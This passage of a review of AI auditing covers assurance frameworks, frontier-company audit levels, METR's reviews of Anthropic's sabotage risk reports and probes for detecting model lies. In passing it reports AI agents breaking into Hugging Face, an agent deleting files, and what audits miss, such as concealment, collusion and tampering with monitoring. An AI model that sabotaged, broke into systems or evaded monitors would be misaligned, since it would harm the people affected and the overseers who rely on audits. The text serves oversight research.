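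Kim and colleagues concede that experts working without a framework might find similar problems, but argue that a standard method would still help organisations know what to expect and outsiders compare systems. Researchers could test both points much sooner with a smaller study. They could give the same system to several pairs of assessors, with half of the pairs using the framework, and compare the faults they found and the grades they gave. If assessors using the same matrix gave different grades, the claim that outsiders could compare systems would be hard to defend.

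### Reasons to accept or refuse an assessment

Kim and colleagues agree with their sceptical expert that companies currently have too little incentive to undergo assurance. An assessment costs money, takes up staff time and may produce an embarrassing report. Kim and colleagues hope early assessments will lower the cost, because abandoning a bad idea is cheaper than abandoning a finished product.

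Customer demand may be another reason. The Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025) reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC said they were preparing to sell AI assurance, partly because clients wanted proof that AI systems work and are safe. Some companies have already let outsiders appraise their work on AI. IT Brief UK reports that IBM Consulting, Infosys and a third firm took part in a pilot of CMMI AIM, a model for rating how well organisations manage AI. These companies are hardly typical, because IBM Consulting and Infosys sell AI services and can use a good rating to attract customers. IBM Consulting also sponsored the group that developed the model's AI content.

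Companies might also agree to an assessment just for show. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regularly publishing the reports would pressure companies to improve. But some employers in New York reportedly paid for an audit and then kept the results private, even though the law required publication. If assessments are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide might decline them to avoid having to publish the results.

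CDT (2025), a digital rights group in Washington, argues that an assessment's independence depends on who chooses the systems, who decides the questions and who controls the release of the findings. Kim and colleagues' framework does well on the questions, because they wrote them in advance and an organisation cannot simply remove the awkward ones. It does less well on the other two, because the organisation can still choose which system to submit and no rule obliges anyone to publish the report.

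### PwC's interest

Kim and colleagues received funding from NIST and from Carnegie Mellon's Digital Transformation and Innovation Center, a research centre sponsored by PwC. The accountancy firm committed $11 million to create the centre, according to the Pittsburgh radio station WESA, and the centre opened in 2017. Its faculty director is Rayid Ghani, one of the paper's two senior authors, and the university lists PwC staff among the centre's leaders.

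In June 2025, PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI, a service that offers companies an independent view of their AI systems and the controls around them. PwC therefore sells the kind of service that the research it funded describes as necessary. The service may differ from the Carnegie Mellon framework. PwC UK says it follows professional assurance standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whereas Kim and colleagues wrote their own criteria.

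The funding calls for more caution about the conclusion that the world needs third-party assurance than about the individual findings. Some findings are awkward for a firm that sells assurance, especially the lawyer's doubt that any company would submit to it. Kim and colleagues also put their questions, matrix and report template online, so researchers with no connection to PwC could repeat the trials and ask for the missing outcome data.

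## Auditing general-purpose models and the companies that build them

One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues thought their framework was less suitable for general-purpose models. Most other frameworks have the same difficulty, because they start from a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single purpose. A hospital might use it to summarise notes, a bank to answer complaints and a programmer to write code, and the company that trained it may know little about these uses.

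In a SMACTR audit, the developer could describe the model's purpose and the people it might harm only in very general terms. A hospital using the model could be more specific, but it can't see how the developer trained the model, and the developer might replace it next month. A fault in the model can also spread to every product built on it. A powerful model can be dangerous even outside a product, because the developer's staff may use it long before its release or a thief may copy it.

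### Three layers of audit

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, respond by dividing the work into three kinds of audit:

- A governance audit examines the company that provides the model, including who is accountable and how the company manages risk.
- A model audit tests the model itself after its initial training but before its release. It covers qualities such as performance, robustness, security and truthfulness.
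- An application audit examines a product built on the model. It checks whether the product is legal and does its job, and then follows its effects on people over time.

The results of each audit inform the others. Suppose a governance audit finds that a developer kept poor records of the languages in its training data. The model's auditors therefore test it in many languages and find that it makes more mistakes in Welsh. A school in Wales uses the model in a homework tutor, so the tutor's auditors know to test it in Welsh, and they find that it gives pupils wrong explanations of fractions. They tell the developer's auditors, who add fractions to the next model audit and ask why the developer's complaints process missed the problem.

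This exchange depends on companies sharing bad results, which they may have little reason to do. If the developer kept the model audit confidential, the school might never hear about the weakness in Welsh. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues also accept that auditors lack good measures for qualities such as truthfulness, that the institutions to carry out such audits barely exist, and that audits cannot deal with every social risk. Their paper proposes an approach but does not report a trial of it.

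### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer a much more detailed plan for the first two layers. They want third-party auditors to check the safety and security claims of companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would also measure each company against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry, using information that the public cannot see. The plan is mainly for companies that keep their models' weights private. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

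The audits would cover four types of risk:

1. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud.
2. Behaviour that nobody intended, such as an AI agent deleting important files.
3. Theft of or tampering with models and data.
4. Harm that develops through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

Slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, are outside the plan.

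Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. They describe four ways in which this can happen:

- The auditors examine the company's best-known product, while a riskier version is in use by its own researchers or a few large customers.
- The model stays the same, but the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
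- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still carry it out as a series of innocent-looking steps.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the weights are easier to break into. A thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

Auditors would look at models and the software around them, governance, and computing hardware. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a company can't account for some of the computing power it has used, it may be keeping poor records or hiding a model.

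Brundage and colleagues leave application audits to others, but they think a product audit can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which the table summarises. An API is the interface through which other software uses a model.

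| Level | Length | Access | What auditors should catch | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
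| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Carelessness, broken policies and selective reporting in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
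| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An assurance level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusions, so auditors at AAL-3 could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Customers could easily mistake a high level for a good result.

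Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification and could be used to check compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

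An audit's conclusion can go out of date within days if the model or its settings change. Each report should therefore state the conditions its conclusion depends on, and the company should lose the assurance when those conditions no longer hold. Slow-changing matters such as governance might need a full review once or twice a year, while automated checks would monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

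### One claim at two levels

Suppose a company claims that its safeguards stop customers from using its model to break into computer systems. A filter blocks suspicious requests, and company policy allows exceptions only for security firms that the head of security has approved. (The company and the findings are invented.)

An AAL-1 audit takes three weeks. The model readily writes working attack code when the filter is off, so the claim depends on the filter. The auditors try several hundred disguised requests with the filter on, and almost all fail. They read the policy and interview the head of security, who says that 12 firms have exceptions. They report that they found no serious weakness in the filter and that they accepted the company's account of the exceptions without checking it.

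An AAL-2 audit takes four months. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and discover that it ran one of them four times and published only the best result. They confirm that they are testing the same model customers use. They also compare the live system with the approval records and find 19 accounts with the filter off, seven of them without approval. Sales staff explain that some large customers had complained about false alarms.

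The filter works almost as well as the first audit suggested, but the claim is false. More testing through the API would not have revealed the seven accounts, because the fault was in the sales department. Even the second team could miss an unfiltered copy of the model that researchers were using privately, if nobody told the auditors about it. Under AAL-3, auditors could inspect any system and use the computing records to search for hidden ones.

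### Independence and payment

Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. People who moved between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before working on an audit. Auditors would choose their own tests. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

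Payment is the weakest part of the plan. An auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but the auditor may still want to be hired again, as with the bias audits in New York. In other industries, auditors' independence comes into question if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues admit that AI auditors might struggle to stay below such a limit because there are few frontier companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues don't settle who that should be, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

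The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models for AI companies, and of the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. These staff know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain from a rule that made audits compulsory.

### The path to adoption

Brundage and colleagues expect customers, investors and insurers to create some of the demand for audits. That demand may not be enough, because some developers sell little to other businesses and others may profit from cutting corners. Governments could also require an audit at a stated level before they buy AI for uses such as health care and defence.

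They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results, which would test the audit's quality much better than reading the report. Unlike the board that Manheim and colleagues propose, it would focus more on auditors than on the rules for AI systems.

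Auditors may need legal protection too, since a company could sue over an honest report that caused its share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues support narrow protection for auditors who follow good practice. They are more cautious about liability shields for AI companies, an idea that Falco and colleagues left vague. Brundage and colleagues think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off.

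Deciding what to audit against is a harder problem. Existing laws mostly require frontier companies to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. Until better standards exist, auditors will often measure a company against rules it wrote itself.

There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. But this evidence only supports testing models, and nobody has yet shown that the higher assurance levels work.

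### Internal audit and compliance reviews

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sets out four choices for a company: which risks to audit, who does the work, how often, and what information the auditors see. It compares audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings stay current for longer, but they provide little evidence about what the model can do.

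The paper describes advantages of a mixed team, with a permanent head of audit inside the company and outside specialists for particular tasks. The company could then limit its most sensitive information to a few employees. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but outside specialists can do little to check the head of audit's work if they see only what that person gives them.

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest a narrower task for outsiders, which is to check whether a company is following its safety framework, its published policy for managing catastrophic risks. They describe options ranging from minimalist to comprehensive for who does the review, what the reviewers see and how much they publish. They acknowledge that reviews could leak secrets, cost money and damage reputations.

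A compliance review is easier than a full audit because the company has already written the criteria. But if the framework is vague, the company can comply without doing much.

### What the companies have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

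The scores for audit vary widely. The table shows eight of the companies.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and Nvidia also scored 0% for internal audit. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, did best on external audit because it promised one every year. Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year, but the reviewer would only have to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept the risk low. All 12 companies scored 0% on whether they promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

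These scores measure written promises, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to promise things they will seldom have to do. Scoring also involves judgement, and two of the researchers, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The wording still matters, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and phrases such as "may consider" make a violation hard to prove.

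Frameworks have also changed since the scoring. Anthropic had scored 50%, the joint highest mark, for its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A reviewer who checked only for compliance would have to accept the new version. But Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which give outsiders more specific claims to check.

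### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic let METR see unredacted drafts, whereas readers of the public version can't tell whether the missing passages would weaken the argument. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of these researchers work for METR.

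Later reviews led to changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. METR then updated its review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. METR (2026) had expected a similar revision in March, after reviewing a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed an 11-month gap in one of its safety filters that it had not noticed earlier, which is the kind of failure continuous monitoring is supposed to catch.

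METR has also tried a broader approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the AI agents that the companies' own staff use. The report states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge how much a redacted report is worth, and other auditors could easily include one.

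### Why companies limit access

AI companies have several reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor might leak trade secrets, or pass one company's ideas to a competitor that uses the same audit firm. Training data and conversations with users may contain personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material. If someone stole a model's weights through an auditor, the company could not get them back. Even ordinary API access carries some risk, since people have used APIs to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

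Companies already manage similar risks when they share secrets with financial auditors or potential buyers. An AI company could have auditors work in its offices on monitored computers, or split the most sensitive information among several auditors. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware that let an evaluator test a model while keeping each side's information private. It worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

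Another option is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. Inspectors already work this way in American nuclear power stations and large banks, but they work for the government. An evaluator the company has chosen may find it harder to be critical.

Companies may also limit access because an auditor might find something embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside investigation was by three METR researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Some of these limits may have protected real secrets,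 but six days is very little time to investigate such a serious incident.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with other resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings each probe had access to, how many of the model's answers it had, and the probe's size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

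The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More answers and larger probes helped most. Increasing the number of answers from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference between the groups already appears in the answers.

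The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different input from the one requested. A probe given only the final answers did no better than guessing, scoring about 0.50 on the scale used for the hip fracture detector, where 1 is perfect. More data and computing power made no difference until the probe had deeper access to the model.

For the third task, the probes looked for lies by four large language models. These results show most clearly how one resource can partly replace another:

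| Examples available | Without the model's internals | With one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A company might therefore be able to give auditors much of what they need without showing them the whole model.

The probes were far less reliable on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made the results worse. Real auditors seldom know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so a high score on the kinds of lies used in training would be weak evidence that a model is honest.

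Goyal and colleagues recognise that three tasks cannot represent every audit. Two of the three used tiny models, and better auditing methods might need fewer resources. They also measured only access to the model. In the invented example of the filter, the auditors needed access to sales staff and approval records, and full access to the model's internals would not have helped. Their results still support matching access to the audit's purpose. A bias audit may need little more than a large number of the model's answers, but an auditor who suspects the developer of cheating has to see the model's internals.

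### Duties in Europe and deadlines in the United States

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must also make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how the company manages serious risks, though they can choose who does the work. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

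In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By the same date, each must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines come from a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, and there is no penalty for missing them. A bill introduced in Congress in July would make audits compulsory for frontier companies.

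A company could meet the commitment either by hiring a small team for a three-week test through an API or by giving several firms years of access to its staff and records. The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies will choose their auditors about a month before they have to settle the standards for their own controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, and Reuters gives 31 January 2027 for the minimum standards on internal controls.

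## What reviews of many frameworks have found

Researchers, governments and companies have published hundreds of tools and frameworks for checking AI systems, including SMACTR and capAI. Five reviews from 2023 to 2026 collected many of them and counted which stages, people and parts of a system they cover. The counts show how common the weaknesses of individual frameworks are, although the reviews also have weaknesses.

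### Risk frameworks in 2022

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks, collected in November 2022. They wanted frameworks that organisations were already using, so they left out academic papers, such as the one that proposed SMACTR. Government agencies had published nine of the 16.

Nine frameworks named the lifecycle stages they applied to, and six of those covered the whole lifecycle. Only one, a toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sorted its checks by stage. A Dutch framework for public bodies grouped its checks more roughly, by a system's input, processing and output. It was also the only one that clearly specified who should answer the questions at each stage.

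Staff given one long, unsorted list of questions must work out which ones apply now, and they may leave an important one until it is too late to act on the answer.

Thirteen of the frameworks relied on questionnaires or checklists, so their results depended on the judgement of whoever filled them in. Five set out specific ways to reduce the risks they identified. Only two covered the risks that would remain afterwards.

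Xia and colleagues conclude that the frameworks generally consider the entire lifecycle, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that six of the 16 do. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it examined an August 2022 draft of NIST's framework and predates the adoption of the EU AI Act.

### Tools for auditors

Besides measuring a model, an auditor has to find out which systems might be harmful, obtain data, report the results and perhaps press for changes. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked for tools that help with each of these tasks. Between August 2022 and September 2023 they collected 390 tools from audit studies, news articles, government reports and web searches. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools.

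| Task | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Pressing for changes | 13 |
| Getting access through the company | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools help with several tasks. The largest group includes 75 statements of principles and similar documents, but only six methods for developing standards together with the people a system affects.

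A small number of tools doesn't always mean a serious gap. Auditors can write reports in an ordinary word processor, so they may not need special software to communicate their results. They can do much less when a company refuses to share its data, and lack of access was one of the most common complaints in the interviews. An auditor from a non-profit said that companies usually let in people "willing to say nice things about whatever the technology is being audited".

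For-profit companies built three quarters of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a model or its data. These companies can therefore decide what auditors see, and they often ask in advance what the auditors plan to study. Some auditors stay independent by writing programs that collect data from public websites, but these programs break easily and take a lot of work to maintain.

Some interviewees found the checklists in existing standards too vague, while others thought they focused too much on fairness and neglected matters such as privacy. Few auditors seem to follow a common method. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, of whom 62% used existing tools but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

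The researchers recruited interviewees through their professional networks and recommendations, and 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America. The complaints are useful evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how common each problem is worldwide.

### Tools without published tests

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues examined whether the makers of such tools had tested them. They searched two academic databases and added the tools from five earlier reviews, including the one by Ojewale and colleagues. They kept 226 tools that gave concrete guidance, such as code, questionnaires or detailed instructions.

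Only 82 of these (36%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether the tool was easy to use or had the intended effect. The other 144 had none. (The paper gives this number as 151 in one place, which doesn't fit its total or its percentages.)

The review accepts a hypothetical case study as evidence of validation, so the invented photo booth would count for SMACTR. The later audit of a real hip fracture detector would not count, because the review looked only at each tool's own documentation and other researchers published the audit separately. The figure of 36% may therefore include tools that have never been tried on a real system and omit some that have.

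Organisations also use tools that have no published validation. BABL AI's clients, for example, pay for criterion audits, although apparently nobody has compared these with simpler audits. Organisations may choose a tool because the law requires it, a customer asks for it or their staff already know it. Without validation, they have little reason to expect the tool to work. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that few busy teams will search for later studies that could show whether it does.

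The 82 validated tools cover some people and stages much better than others:

| Person the tool is for | Share of validated tools | Stage it addresses | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 78% | Building the model | 60% |
| Designers | 54% | Collecting data | 50% |
| Leaders | 18% | Monitoring | 27% |
| End-users | 11% | Deployment | 23% |
| Affected communities | 10% | Deciding whether to build | 17% |

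Only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, helps affected communities at the stage when an organisation decides whether to build a system. It brings members of a community into decisions about AI. Many of the other tools for communities deal with monitoring. One is a browser extension that tells people who may be targeting them with political advertisements, but only after the targeting has begun.

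Three validated tools address both the decision to build and monitoring. Two of them, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, also address every stage in between.

Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of tools and largely agreed on the stages and roles. But the researchers have an interest in the result, because they used the gaps they found to help justify the assurance framework they later tried on two systems.

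### Measures of the model

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 257 papers published up to early 2024 and found 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Almost half of the measures concerned fairness, and about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Few dealt with principles such as dignity or responsibility.

Of the measures, 57% assess the model, 43% its output, a quarter how people interact with the output, and 16% the data. Some measures cover more than one part. Only 3% assess the full system, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), and most of those deal with sustainability, such as how much energy the system uses. Two of the three researchers worked on both reviews.

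Rismani and colleagues distinguish a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, from the harm people experience. For example, the HONEST score measures how often a language model completes a sentence with offensive words. A high score indicates a hazard, but it does not show who read the words or how the words affected those readers. The reviewers found no case in the 257 papers where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced.

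Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. SMACTR does not specify this either.

The review covers only published measures, so it can't show which measures companies use most. A company might ignore hundreds of fairness measures and rely on one unpublished test of the whole system. This limitation is less likely to explain the finding about harm, because a researcher who had traced a measurement to a real injury would have good reason to publish it.

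### A fault between the parts

Davis and colleagues reviewed what they call system integration audits, which cover how a system's parts work together as well as the model itself. The aerospace industry has used these audits since the 1960s because a part that works well alone can fail when connected to others.

Suppose a hospital has a model that uses blood tests to warn doctors about kidney failure. The hospital's records give one patient's result as "1,2", with a comma as the decimal mark. The software that sends the records to the model removes the comma, so the model receives 12 and raises an alarm.

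An auditor who checks the records finds that they are correct. Another tests the model on a standard set of cases and finds it accurate, since a patient whose result really was 12 would be seriously ill. Both components pass, but the hospital's patients still get false alarms. To find the fault, an auditor has to send a known record through the whole chain and compare it with what the model receives. (The hospital is invented, but Davis and colleagues also use a formatting error in patient records as an example.)

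They identify three places where such faults can occur:

- **Between the components of one system**, as with the missing comma. Developers often carry out these audits because they have access to the data and the model.
- **Between a system and its surroundings.** Doctors might misunderstand a correct warning, or ignore it because they have seen too many false ones. Audits of this kind often involve domain experts and end-users.
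- **Between one AI system and another.** A commercial language model might summarise a patient's records and leave out a detail that the hospital's own model needs.

When the systems belong to different companies, the hospital may also lose a service it relies on. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Testing Claude's answers would not have revealed this risk.

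### Fifty-eight documents on integration

AI researchers rarely use the term "system integration", so Davis and colleagues could not rely on searching for it. In November 2024 they instead searched six databases for work on AI auditing and added papers from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 documents. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58 that examined connections beyond the model.

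Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an audit rather than apply an existing method. The proposals include more than 28 approaches, such as scorecards, simulations and plug-ins. About a third of the documents deal with health care, the most common field. Fewer than 30% deal with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, although companies build these into more products than any other kind of model.

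Only 26 documents (44.8%) use the word "auditor", and most of these do not state the auditor's position or qualifications. Many describe audits in which several people share the work. Sharing the work can help, as when a radiologist and a data scientist review a model's mistakes together, but it may also leave nobody clearly responsible for the conclusion.

Davis and colleagues compare these audits with three conditions from aerospace, where auditors are independent and external, follow a recognised standard, and test the whole system for system-level faults. Most of the AI audits do not meet the first two conditions. Nearly three quarters take an internal approach, and fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification.

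The third condition may not be met. The reviewers consider it met because they had selected documents that look beyond the model, but they also criticise many of the documents for treating a model's accuracy as if it were the performance of the whole system. One paper, for example, claims to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measures only the models.

Few of the documents assess qualities that are specific to integration:

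| Quality | Number of documents | What an auditor might ask at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 6 | Do the records and the model use the same number format? |
| Completeness | 5 | Does every record contain the information the model needs? |
| Oversight | 4 | Who has the authority to overrule a warning? |

By comparison, 40 of the 58 assess technical performance. An auditor checking the hospital's whole chain would therefore find many ways to measure the model's accuracy but little guidance on testing the chain's connections.

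Lack of access is again part of the problem. Finding a fault in how two companies' products interact may require examining both, but only a quarter of the documents discuss involving suppliers. Davis and colleagues point out that medical device regulators can get full access to the systems they audit, even though manufacturers have trade secrets too.

A document could qualify for the sample by conducting, proposing, assisting or reviewing an audit, so the 58 documents are varied. They include an interview study of New York's bias auditors and a paper on tools that help people check AI-generated content. Given this variety, it is unsurprising that some name no auditor. Some documents are also closely related. The hip fracture audit and the paper that adapted SMACTR for health care count as two documents, although they share an author and describe the same method.

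Davis and colleagues also did not judge whether each audit achieved its aims. Their review is good evidence that few researchers have published audits of integration, but it does not show how many faults such audits find. It does not cover standards from ISO or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), or unpublished industry practice.

Work on the subject has continued since the search ended, including Brundage and colleagues' plan for auditing frontier companies. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors should keep checking systems after release, because users and data change. They propose setting a limit for each important property, such as fairness, and continually estimating the risk that the system has crossed it. The hospital could do this by tracking its rate of false alarms, which would rise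 sharply if a software update started removing commas.

### How far the reviews agree

The reviews counted different things, so they can confirm each other on only a few points. Rismani and colleagues found that most measures assess the model or its output. Davis and colleagues found that technical performance was the quality assessed most often, even though they had selected work that looked beyond the model. Kuehnert and colleagues found few tools that involve the people a system affects, as did Ojewale and colleagues.

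Reviews differ more on how well frameworks cover the lifecycle. Kuehnert and colleagues found few validated tools for the decision to build or for use after release, whereas Xia and colleagues concluded that risk frameworks generally consider every stage. Both could be right, since a framework can consider a stage without providing a tested tool for it. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), another systematic review, mentions only two studies that called for governance at every stage of development.

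Even where the reviews agree, they are not fully independent of each other. Kuehnert and colleagues drew on the tools that Ojewale and colleagues had collected, so the two samples overlap. Leah Davis and AJung Moon helped to write both the review of measures and the review of integration audits, and may have brought the same assumptions to each. The reviews also cover different periods and leave out different things:

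| Review | Sample | Newest material | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 16 risk frameworks | November 2022 | Academic papers |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 390 audit tools | September 2023 | Most tools in languages other than English |
| Rismani and colleagues | 791 measures | February 2024 | Unpublished measures |
| Davis and colleagues | 58 documents | November 2024 | ISO and IEEE standards |
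| Kuehnert and colleagues | 226 tools | Before the paper appeared in February 2025 | Tools for governments and policymakers |

None of these reviews includes the frameworks of 2026, such as the plan for auditing frontier companies or the full version of Kim and colleagues' assurance process. Their percentages describe work published by about the end of 2024. Some of the gaps may have narrowed since then, but a new framework does not fill a gap until someone shows that it works.

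### Audits without consequences

Better audit tools would not be enough to make companies accountable. Ojewale and colleagues define accountability as being judged, with real consequences, for a system's behaviour and effects. An auditor can measure a problem accurately without anyone having to fix it. New York's law, for example, sets no minimum score for hiring tools.

*AI auditing* (2024), by Birhane, Steed and colleagues, who also wrote the review of audit tools, examines audits by people inside and outside universities. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises their argument as a call for auditors to go beyond evaluating a system and decide why they are assessing it and what they want to achieve. For example, someone who wants a company to withdraw a product may need different evidence from someone who wants to help its engineers improve it.

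Some audits do have serious consequences. In one example from the review, the ICO fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. A university researcher with the same evidence would not have had the legal power to do so. Ojewale and colleagues note that early outside audits of facial recognition and crime prediction tools still helped campaigners, and sometimes led to changes in the systems.

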